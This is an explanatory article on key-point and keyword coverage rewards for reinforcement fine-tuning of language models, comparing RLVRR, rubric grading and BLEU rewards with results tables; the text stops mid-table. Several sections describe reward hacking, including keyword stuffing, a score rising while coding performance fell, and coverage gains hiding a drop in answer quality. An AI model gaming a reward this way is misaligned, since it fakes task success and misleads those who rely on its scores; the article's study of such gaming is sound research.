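# Key-point and keyword coverage as a training reward for language models: gaming and robustness to paraphrase

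## What is a coverage reward, and why would anyone train on one?

A coverage reward is a score for training language models that rises with the share of wanted content an answer includes. A developer takes a good answer to a question and lists its main points or keywords. The model then writes several answers to the same question, and a program or a second model counts how many of the listed items appear in each. Training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The method is appealing because it can give an answer partial credit without anyone having to define a perfect one, much as a teacher can mark an essay against a list of points.

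### Fine-tuning by reinforcement

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning is any further training toward a narrower aim. The kind that matters here is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the training algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) map the field's older vocabulary onto language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The policy is the language model itself, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward is usually a single number that arrives only when the answer is complete. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy during training and then scored. Sampling is random, so the same prompt yields different rollouts, and the algorithm learns from the differences between them.

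A raw reward means little by itself, since 0.6 may be superb on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a plain average and called the result group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and each rollout receives an "advantage":

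$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward *μ*, divided by the standard deviation *σ* of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of the rollout's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Clipping limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages drift away from an earlier copy of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the same company, drew 16.

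The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if an answer scores well because of one phrase, the algorithm reinforces the padding around the phrase as much as the phrase itself. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a small difference in score can produce a large advantage. Suppose three of four rollouts score 0.50 and the fourth scores 0.67. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 1.00, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, in general, prompts on which nearly all rollouts score alike produce larger advantages. Under a coverage reward, one extra keyword can therefore give a rollout as large an advantage as a complete answer would.

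### Where the score comes from

Mathematics and programming problems are easy to score. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Trained with these kinds of rewards and no human demonstrations, the paper's first model went from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

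Nothing comparable exists for a question such as "Why does the Earth have seasons?", which has many different good answers and many mediocre ones that deserve partial credit. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) points out that GRPO works with graded scores as well as with right-or-wrong ones. But a trustworthy source for those scores is hard to find, and Yang and colleagues still list rewards for open-ended tasks among the field's open problems.

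One common source of rewards is a learned reward model, a separate network that developers train to predict which answers a judge would prefer. Training one takes a lot of data. DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs of answers for its helpfulness model and had another of its language models judge each pair four times. Using a reward model can also lead to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or even while making that worse. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that during training against the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

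An LLM grader is a language model that reads the rollout and marks which criteria it meets. The criteria often come from a rubric, a weighted list for that prompt. The grader needs no preference data of its own. Yang and colleagues say its known weaknesses are sensitivity to answer order, a bias toward long answers and limited reliability on factually complex material.

Developers can also skip scoring and train the model to reproduce good answers token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This objective penalizes every departure from the reference wording, including harmless ones, and the model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with the reward it proposes, RLVRR, which combines keyword coverage with checks on style. The fine-tuned model's answers were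 slightly closer in meaning to the references than the RLVRR model's on training prompts (0.85 against 0.84 on a similarity scale), but slightly further away on prompts held back from training (0.76 against 0.78). These differences are small, but they are what one would expect if imitation encourages memorizing.

A coverage reward computed from keywords uses a reference answer but ignores most of its wording, and it needs no second network during training. In the same paper, training a model of three billion parameters took 121.6 seconds per step with random numbers as rewards, 122.4 with keywords and style checks, 128.9 with an LLM grader and 131.6 with a reward model. Keywords therefore saved 5 to 7 per cent of the time per step compared with the grader and the reward model, which would hardly justify a worse signal. A better argument for keywords is that the developer needs no preference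 pairs and can read the scoring rule to see exactly what earned each point.

### Key points, keywords and matching

A reference answer is a good answer to the prompt, written by a person or a stronger model, that the rollouts are compared with. For the seasons question, it might be: "The Earth spins on a tilted axis. As it orbits the Sun, each hemisphere in turn leans toward the Sun and gets direct sunlight and longer days."

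A key point is one thing a good answer should say, as an idea and free of any particular words. A keyword is a word or short phrase from the reference answer that stands for part of a key point. This reference answer makes three key points, with two keywords each:

1. The Earth's axis tilts (*tilted*, *axis*).
2. Over the year the hemispheres take turns leaning toward the Sun (*orbits*, *hemisphere*).
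3. The hemisphere that leans toward the Sun gets stronger light for more hours (*direct sunlight*, *longer days*).

String matching checks for exact characters, so it finds *tilted* in "a tilted axis" but misses the same idea in "leans to one side". The simplest coverage reward, direct matching, is the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the rollout, so an answer with three of the six keywords scores 0.5. Semantic matching checks whether the rollout expresses the meaning of a key point, so it should accept "leans to one side" for the tilt. One way to do this is with an LLM grader.

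Recall is the share of wanted content that an answer includes, and precision is the share of the answer's content that is wanted and correct. An answer that makes all three key points and then adds that the Earth is always closest to the Sun in summer has a recall of three out of three and a precision of three out of four. A coverage reward measures recall, so the false fourth claim doesn't lower the score unless the developer adds a penalty for it. For the same reason, a model can score well by keyword stuffing, which means adding keywords to raise the score rather than to convey meaning. For example, "Tilted axis, orbits, hemisphere, direct sunlight, longer days" contains all six keywords without explaining anything.

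### From marking scheme to training target

Evaluators scored answers this way long before anyone trained a language model on the score. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) reported a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the TREC evaluations of search and question-answering systems. Systems answered questions such as "What is mold?", and human assessors listed "information nuggets" for each question. A nugget was a fact that an assessor could mark as present or absent in a response. The assessors labeled some nuggets as vital, and recall was the share of vital nuggets that a response contained. Assessors agreed well enough to compare systems. When a second assessor judged the eight competing runs, only two runs with almost identical scores changed places.

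Precision defeated them, because nobody could say how many facts a free-form response contains in all. Voorhees saw that recall could not stand alone, since a system that returned the entire document collection would get a perfect score on every question. She used length as a crude substitute for precision. Each nugget found earned an allowance of 100 characters, and a response that overran its total allowance lost precision in proportion to the excess. The final score combined precision *P* and recall *R*:

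$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β at 5, the pilot's main setting, the score depends mostly on recall. A response with every vital nugget and twice the permitted length has a precision of 0.5 and still scores 0.96. That leniency probably does little harm in an occasional contest between systems, but a training algorithm that samples thousands of answers is much more likely to find it.

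A year later, Nenkova and Passonneau addressed the problem of wording in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. The existing procedure compared each summary with a single human-written one, and gave some summaries by other humans scores as low as 0.1. Their pyramid method starts from several human summaries of the same material and identifies "content units" that recur among them, however they are worded. In their example about the Lockerbie bombing, three summaries said two Libyans were "indicted" and a fourth said "accused", and all four counted as expressing one unit. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that express it. The score divides the total weight of a summary's units by the highest total possible with that many units, so irrelevant units, which have no weight, lower the score. Allowing for different wordings this way was laborious, because people did the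 matching and scores became dependable only with at least five human summaries per topic.

TREC's assessors matched by meaning as well. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, give an example in which the nugget reads "Harlem civil rights leader", the response reads "New York civil rights activist", and whether they match is a judgment call. They still automated the scoring with Pourpre, which counts the words a nugget and a response share, and its rankings of systems correlated highly with the official ones. This is good evidence that word overlap can rank systems, but weaker evidence that it would work as a reward, because most of the systems copied their answers out of documents and none could have trained against a measure that did not yet exist.

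Language models have since taken over the assessors' work. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) uses them both to write the nuggets and to look for them in each response, with the list serving as an answer key. *NuggetIndex* (2026) notes that a coverage score also gives developers something to optimize, in its case the recall of a retrieval system. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) trains a model on such a score. It adds a score for topic match to a reward for length and uses the sum as the reward in GRPO.

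### What can go wrong

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the seasons question and direct matching scores them on the six keywords. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.41, which gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Text | Keywords | Key points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | "Tilted axis, orbits, hemisphere, direct sunlight, longer days." | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 | +0.90 |
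| Wrong cause | "The Earth orbits the Sun on a tilted axis, but distance causes the seasons: each hemisphere gets direct sunlight and longer days when the Earth is nearest the Sun." | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 | +0.90 |
| Fragment | "The Earth has a tilted axis and orbits the Sun." | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | −0.30 |
| Paraphrase | "Our planet leans to one side as it spins. On its yearly trip round the Sun, first the northern half and then the southern half faces the light more squarely and has more hours of daylight." | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 | −1.51 |

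GRPO would make the word list and the false explanation more likely, and would penalize the only complete and correct answer most. If a perfect reader counted the key points, the paraphrase would get an advantage of +1.61 and the word list −1.15.

The group is contrived. A competent model seldom writes a bare list of words unprompted, and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. Most good answers about the seasons will also use the word "axis" even without a reward for it. How much of this happens in real training is therefore an empirical matter, and it comes down to whether the score can rise without a better answer and whether a correct answer keeps its score when worded differently. Making the score harder to game may make it less robust to paraphrase, and vice versa. A rule loose enough to accept "leans to one side" for *tilted* may also accept phrases it should not, and a rule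 strict enough to reject the word list may also reject more correct paraphrases.

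## How is a coverage reward computed?

RLVRR, which combines keywords with style checks, is a convenient example of a coverage reward because Jiang and colleagues published its prompts, formulas and cost. The test case here is the seasons question, "Why do seasons change?", with a new reference answer that also rules out a common mistake: "Earth's axis is tilted. In summer a hemisphere gets sunlight at a steeper angle and has longer days. Distance to the Sun is not the cause."

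### Building the keyword list

Jiang and colleagues began with 100,000 prompts, had GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) write a reference answer to each, and used 10,000 of the prompts for reinforcement learning. The same model prepared the scoring material. It was first given only the question and listed the key points that an answer must address. It was then given the question, the key points and the reference answer, and picked keywords of one or two words from the reference answer for each key point.

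Because the key points come from the question, they don't depend on what one reference included, and one list can serve several references. But the model may list a key point that the reference never addresses, which leaves no text to take a keyword from. The prompt for the second step also describes keywords as things a good answer should either mention explicitly or accurately reflect, but string matching can only check for explicit mentions.

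For the seasons question, the list looks like this:

1. Earth's axis is tilted (*axis*, *tilted*).
2. In summer a hemisphere gets steeper sunlight for more hours (*steeper angle*, *longer days*).
3. Distance to the Sun is not the cause (*distance*).

Matching ignores capitalization, so "Distance" at the start of a sentence counts. The third key point is a denial, but its keyword names only the thing denied. The keywords make up seven of the reference's 26 words (27%). The average in the RLVRR data was about 15%, so a typical keyword list there covers a smaller share of a much longer answer.

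### Ordered matching

To score a rollout, a program searches it with regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text. For each key point, it writes down every keyword it finds, in order of appearance, and lists a keyword twice if it occurs twice. It does the same for the reference. The program then compares the two sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The content reward is

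$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}\left(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\right)}{\max\left(\text{len}(K_z^m),\ \text{len}(K_y^m)\right)}$$

Here *M* is the number of key points, and *K_z^m* and *K_y^m* are the keyword sequences for key point *m* in the reference *z* and the rollout *y*. Each key point gets a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the mean of these scores.

Suppose the reference has the keywords A, B, C and the rollout has A, C, B, C. The longest common subsequence is A, B, C, with a length of three. Dividing this by four, the length of the longer sequence, gives the key point a score of 0.75. The rollout contains every keyword in the right order, but it loses a quarter of the credit because the extra C makes it longer than the reference.

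A program can find the LCS by filling in a small table. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the LCS length for the first *i* keywords of one sequence and the first *j* of the other, with *L* = 0 when either is empty. Then

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1)+1 & \text{if keyword } i \text{ equals keyword } j\\ \max\left(L(i-1,\,j),\ L(i,\,j-1)\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a handful of keywords per key point, this takes almost no time.

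The order of keywords matters only within a key point. A rollout can dismiss distance first and discuss the tilt last without losing reward, because the program compares each key point's keywords separately. It also searches the whole rollout for each key point, so *axis* counts toward the first key point wherever it appears, even in a sentence about something else.

A single reference fixes one choice of words, so Jiang and colleagues gave each prompt three and extracted keywords from each of them. The rollout then gets its best score for each key point:

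$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_{i}\ \frac{\text{len}\left(\text{LCS}(K_{z_i}^m, K_{y_i}^m)\right)}{\max\left(\text{len}(K_{z_i}^m),\ \text{len}(K_{y_i}^m)\right)}$$

The index *i* runs over the references. Because the maximum is inside the sum, a rollout can use the first reference's vocabulary on one key point and the third's on another.

### Direct matching on the same answer

Direct matching ignores order and repetition. With *K* as the full set of keywords, its formula is

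$$r_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\mathbf{1}[k \text{ appears in } y]$$

The indicator **1**[...] is 1 when the keyword appears at least once and 0 otherwise. When Jiang and colleagues used this rule instead of the ordered one, the resulting model was much worse.

An honest answer that keeps the reference's terms might read: "The seasons change because Earth's axis is tilted. The hemisphere leaning toward the Sun gets light at a steeper angle and has longer days. Distance from the Sun plays no part." Ordered matching against the single reference above gives the following results.

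| Key point | Keywords in the reference | Keywords in the rollout | LCS ÷ longer sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | axis, tilted | axis, tilted | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 |
| Light and hours | steeper angle, longer days | steeper angle, longer days | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 |
| Distance | distance | distance | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 |

The mean is 1.0. Direct matching finds five of five keywords and also gives 1.0.

The two rules give different scores if the answer stops before its last sentence. Direct matching then finds four of five keywords and gives 0.8. Ordered matching gives (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.67, because each key point has an equal share of the reward however few keywords it has. *Distance* counts for a third of the score, while *axis* and *tilted* share a third between them. So the way the extracting model groups keywords determines how much each one counts, although nobody chose those weights.

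### Style checks and the filter

Keywords carry no information about layout or length. For these, GPT-4o-mini wrote three to six short Python functions per prompt, each of which returns true or false for some measurable feature of the reference, such as its word count, number of paragraphs or use of headings. The prompt told it to leave factual content out of the checks and to allow small variations. It also gave each check a weight *w_n*, with the weights adding up to 1. The style reward is the total weight of the checks that a rollout passes:

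$$r_s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \cdot \text{CodeEval}_n(y)$$

A length check for the seasons answer might look like this:

```python
def evaluate(answer: str) -> bool:
    return 20 <= len(answer.split()) <= 35
```

Suppose this check has a weight of 0.5, a ban on bullet points has 0.3, and a limit of four sentences has 0.2. The honest answer has 31 words in three sentences and passes all three checks. If the policy wrote the same sentences as a bulleted list, the style reward would fall from 1.0 to 0.7.

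The final reward is the plain average of content and style, so the bulleted version would get (1.0 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.85. An answer with perfect formatting but none of the keywords gets 0.5, the same as an answer with every keyword that fails every formatting check. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so when all the rollouts for a prompt have the same style score, only the differences in content affect training. When rollouts differ in both, a difference in layout can outweigh a missing key point.

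Before training, Jiang and colleagues also scored each reference answer against its own keywords and Python checks, and dropped the item if both the content and style scores were below 0.7. This should catch keywords that don't occur in the reference and Python checks that don't work. The filter is lenient, because a reference compared with itself scores 1 on every key point for which the program finds at least one keyword. If key points with no findable keyword count as 0, they must make up more than 30% of the key points before the content score drops below 0.7. Even then, the item stays if its style score is at least 0.7. The filter also can't detect unimportant keywords that appear in the reference, since they match perfectly.

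### Terms in translation

Similarly, a sentence can have many good translations even when a technical term in it may have only one. *TAT-R1* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that covers the terms, and uses COMET, a learned metric of translation quality, for the rest of the wording.

Their keywords come from a word-alignment model, SimAlign, which works out which word of a translation corresponds to which word of the source. They run it once on the source and the reference translation, and once on the source and the rollout. They keep only the pairs whose source word is a noun, on the grounds that nouns vary less between good translations than sentence structure or conjunctions do. The word reward counts the pairs that reference and rollout share:

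$$R_{\text{word}} = \frac{|A_{\text{ref}} \cap A_{\text{roll}}|}{\text{len}(S) + \text{len}(P)}$$

*A*_ref and *A*_roll are the sets of noun pairs for the reference and the rollout, and *S* and *P* are the source text and the rollout's translation, measured in words. Suppose the source is "The patient has a fracture" and the reference is "Der Patient hat eine Fraktur". The noun pairs are *patient–Patient* and *fracture–Fraktur*. A rollout identical to the reference gets 2 ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.2. One that uses the everyday word *Bruch* for the fracture gets 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. One with both terms but five needless words gets 2 ÷ 15, or about 0.13. Li and colleagues put the output's length in the denominator to stop the model from getting a high reward with very long translations.

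A second reward scores the order of the terms. From the sequence A, B, C it forms every ordered pair, AB, AC and BC, and takes the share of the reference's pairs that the rollout preserves:

$$R_{\text{order}} = \frac{|OD(A_{\text{ref}}) \cap OD(A_{\text{roll}})|}{|OD(A_{\text{ref}})|}$$

*OD* stands for the set of ordered pairs. An order reward based on these pairs penalizes a term that has moved a long way more than the LCS does. If the reference has A, B, C and the rollout has C, A, B, only the pair AB keeps its order, so the reward is 1/3, whereas the LCS is A, B and would give 2/3. The pair-based reward also penalizes additions less, because extra terms in the rollout don't enlarge the denominator.

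A third reward applies to the reasoning that the policy writes before it translates. It is the share of the reference's noun pairs for which both the source word and its translation appear in the reasoning. The words are matched directly, with no adjustment for length. With this reward, the model began to discuss how to translate particular terms, instead of making mostly generic statements about the need to translate accurately.

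The total reward is 0 if the output breaks the required format. Otherwise it is

$$R = R_{\text{COMET}} + R_{\text{word}} + \tfrac{1}{10}R_{\text{order}} + \tfrac{1}{10}R_{\text{think}}$$

In the fracture example, the coverage terms contribute at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Coverage here adjusts a general quality score, whereas in RLVRR it makes up half of the reward.

Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 16,124 Chinese–English examples, then tested its terminology on 500 English–German sentence pairs, a language pair absent from the training data. The model translated 53.3% of terms correctly before training and 54.4% after training on COMET alone. The share was 55.6% with the word reward, 55.7% with the word and order rewards together, and 56.4% with all three rewards. Two learned quality metrics also improved on this test.

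Results were less favorable on general Chinese–English translation. The coverage rewards raised the average of three metrics, but the whole gain came from BLEU, which counts runs of words shared with the reference. The two learned metrics fell by less than one point in each direction of translation. So the coverage rewards brought the wording closer to the references without clearly improving general quality.

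Using BLEU itself as a reward alongside COMET did more damage. On the German test, one of the learned metrics fell from 70.3 to 66.5 with BLEU, but rose from 70.3 to 73.8 when the three term rewards replaced it. This supports rewarding matches on only a few chosen words, at least where those words are technical terms with little room for variation.

### Criteria and an LLM grader

With an LLM grader, the items on the list are full statements. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used OpenAI models to turn reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, though the average came to only 7.5. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded the rollouts. In the version they call explicit aggregation, the grader decides separately whether a rollout meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it accepts:

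$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *c_j* is 1 if the grader accepts criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w_j* is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues note that a mathematics reward is the special case in which the only criterion is a match with the known answer. If the three key points about the seasons became equally weighted criteria, a grader that read the honest answer correctly would accept all three, and the reward would be 1.0.

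The model that writes the rubric also gives each criterion a label, which sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a "pitfall", meaning an error to avoid. One medical example asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends starting with about 150 mEq. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. The safe dose is one of the essential criteria, but a rollout that misses only that one still scores 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 0.81, even though the user asked for the dose.

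Pitfalls bring a little precision into a score that otherwise measures recall, and their effect depends on how the formula treats them. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a rollout earns the weight by not making the error. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a later paper on rubric rewards, gives a standard formula in which pitfalls have negative weights:

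$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

In this formula from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), *s_i* is 1 when the rollout meets a criterion or commits the error a pitfall describes. The denominator includes only positive weights, and clipping sets any negative total to 0.

Suppose a developer keeps the first two key points about the seasons as essential criteria and replaces the third with a pitfall, which is attributing the seasons to distance from the Sun. An answer that makes both points but also blames distance gets 2 ÷ 2.9, or 0.69, if the pitfall is phrased positively, and (2 − 0.9) ÷ 2, or 0.55, if it has a negative weight. An answer with no content avoids the pitfall, so it gets 0.9 ÷ 2.9, or 0.31, under the positive phrasing. The negative weight gives it 0, which seems better. A drawback of clipping is that further errors make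 no difference once a rollout's total falls to 0.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric with its labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10. They rescale this rating to between 0 and 1. This method doesn't require anyone to set numerical weights, but a developer can no longer recompute the score from a list of accepted and rejected criteria.

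### What the computation costs

Jiang and colleagues report that preparing RLVRR's data cost $21.36 in GPT-4o-mini fees, or about a fifth of a cent per prompt.

| Step | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Additional references | 20,000 | $8.33 |
| Key points | 10,000 | $1.71 |
| Keywords | 30,000 | $7.06 |
| Style checks | 10,000 | $4.26 |

The total covers the 10,000 training prompts but not the original reference answers or the work on any items the filter later dropped. Even if the full cost was several times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of running the eight data-center GPUs used for training.

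Compared with random rewards, RLVRR added 0.71% to the time per training step, and the reward model added 8.28%. The reward model had eight billion parameters, which is unusually large for a policy of three billion. With a bigger policy, generating and learning from the rollouts would take longer, so the reward model's share of the time would probably shrink.

Step times also exclude an LLM grader's fees. Eight rollouts for each of 10,000 prompts produce 80,000 answers to grade in one pass through the data. If the grader judges seven or eight criteria in separate calls, that pass takes roughly 600,000 calls. A second training run requires all those calls again, while a keyword list can be reused at no cost.

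## Does training on coverage produce better models?

RLVRR takes little compute, so it would be useful even if it only matched a reward model. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, it did slightly better. But the keywords alone did not produce that lead, and the evidence on simpler word-overlap rewards is contradictory.

### RLVRR's results

Jiang and colleagues trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the instruct version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has also been trained to answer requests. Each run made one pass through 10,000 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, and the published scores are averages of three runs.

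They tested the models on five benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. In MT-Bench, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. IFEval checks with a program whether answers follow explicit instructions about wording and format, and FollowBench checks similar constraints with both rules and a judge. The judge was always GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the plain average of the five scores, and MT-Bench has little effect on it because its scores only go up to 10. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

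| Training | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen2.5-7B base | Llama 3.1 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| LLM grader | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Imitation, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

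RLVRR beat the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points on all three. It also raised the smaller Qwen instruct model from 29.3 to 36.4 and the larger from 41.0 to 46.4, while training with the reward model raised them to 33.7 and 44.5.

RLVRR's lead over imitation with ten times as many prompts is less impressive. It is 0.6 points on the 3B model, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied. RLVRR also used three references per prompt, so it needed 30,000 reference answers rather than 10,000. Still, the trained model's answers seem to be good training data. A fresh 3B base model scored 29.2 after imitating 10,000 of them, compared with 26.7 after imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers.

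RLVRR's lead over the reward model comes mostly from following explicit constraints. On the 7B base model, it led by 4.6 points on IFEval and 5.6 on FollowBench, but by only 0.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on Arena-Hard.

The choice of judge complicates the comparison, because OpenAI made both GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the references, and GPT-4.1-mini, which judged the answers. A policy that picks up the first model's vocabulary and layout might score higher with the second for reasons unrelated to quality. This can't explain the IFEval result, which is scored by a program. When Llama 3 70B wrote the references and scoring material instead, RLVRR's average on the 3B model fell from 31.1 to 28.9, practically the same as the reward model's 28.8. Either the weaker references made the reward worse or the policy lost an unfair advantage with the judge, and the experiment can't show which.

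RLVRR did not visibly harm performance on other tasks. The 3B base model's average on four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming rose from 65.7 to 70.0. The instruct version gained only 0.6 points, so much of the base model's gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. However, these tests use short answers or code and would not reveal many faults in a long explanation.

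In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with ordinary rubric rewards raised a 4B model's average on seven benchmarks by 6.4 points. In the domain the training targeted, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while a separate score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Some decline was to be expected, because the untrained model had earned its high appropriateness score partly by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required. But the drop was large, and neither the benchmark average nor the coverage score showed it.

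### How much do the keywords contribute?

Jiang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the reward and retrained the 3B base model each time.

| Reward | Five-benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords picked without first listing key points | 30.2 |
| Keywords without style checks | 28.3 |
| TF-IDF keywords, 15% of the reference's words | 27.4 |
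| TF-IDF keywords, 30% of the reference's words | 27.2 |
| Random keywords, 15% of the reference's words | 27.0 |
| Style checks without keywords | 18.1 |

TF-IDF is a formula from document search that gives high scores to words that are frequent in one text but rare in others. Choosing keywords with it worked hardly better than choosing them at random after removing common words such as "the" and "of". Doubling the number of TF-IDF keywords didn't help.

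Keywords chosen by a language model were clearly better than random words from the reference, but the random words worked surprisingly well. Style checks alone gave 18.1. Adding random words raised this to 27.0, and adding the chosen keywords instead raised it to 31.1. So about two-thirds of the keywords' contribution required no judgment about which words mattered. Random content words probably still indicate the answer's subject and how much it should cover. For the seasons question, *hemisphere* and *summer* would reward an answer for staying on the subject even if *tilted* wasn't on the list.

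The keyword-only reward, without style checks, scored 28.3 overall, the same as the LLM grader and slightly below the reward model. It beat the reward model on IFEval (36.6 against 32.8) and FollowBench (50.1 against 47.6), but lost on AlpacaEval 2 (19.6 against 22.4) and Arena-Hard (28.5 against 33.7). Adding the style checks raised the Arena-Hard score by 6.8 points but the IFEval score by only 1.1. The likely reason they helped least on IFEval, even though it tests format, is that they teach the policy to lay out answers as GPT-4o-mini does, which helps when a judge compares two answers but not when a prompt sets its own unusual requirements.

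### Combining coverage with mathematics

Jiang and colleagues trained the 3B base model on mathematics and open-ended questions in the same run, using a right-or-wrong reward for mathematics and RLVRR for the open-ended questions.

| Training prompts and reward | Six mathematics tests | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics, right or wrong | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics, RLVRR | 51.1 | 25.3 |
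| 10,000 open-ended, RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 of each, right or wrong plus RLVRR | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| 5,000 of each, right or wrong plus reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The RLVRR run trained on both mathematics and open-ended prompts matched the mathematics-only run on mathematics and came within half a point of the open-ended-only run on open-ended tasks. This is useful in practice because one training run can use both kinds of prompt.

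It is less clear that learning to cover key points improves mathematical reasoning. Training only on open-ended prompts raised the mathematics average by 3.7 points. But on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, random rewards raised the same base model's score from 54.0 to 59.7, and RLVRR raised it to 60.6, so most of that improvement evidently didn't depend on what the reward measured. With the 7B model, however, random rewards lowered the MATH score by 1.1 points, while RLVRR raised it by 0.7.

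### Rewarding overlap with the whole reference

Choosing keywords may be unnecessary if a reward can simply compare the rollout with the entire reference. BLEU does this by counting *n*-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

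Here *p_n* is the share of the rollout's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference, so BLEU measures precision. The weights *w_n* are normally 1/4 each. BP, which depends on the rollout's length *c* and the reference's length *r*, is a brevity penalty to stop very short answers from scoring well.

The honest answer about the seasons contains every keyword and gets 1.0 under ordered matching. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, it shares 18 of its 31 words with the reference, 12 of its 30 word pairs, 9 of its 29 triples and 7 of its 28 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 0.37. It loses credit for "plays no part" because the reference says "is not the cause". But BLEU's brevity penalty alone would reduce the score of a bare seven-word list of the keywords by 93%.

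Researchers trained translation systems on BLEU long before GRPO existed. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *BLEUBERI* that the gradients in this earlier work were noisy and that training often made the output worse. They thought stronger base models, better references and newer algorithms might change the result, so they tried BLEU as a GRPO reward for general requests.

Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and trained on the 5,000 for which the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote a little under half of the references in the collection, and language models wrote the rest. They averaged the results of four benchmarks, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

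| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
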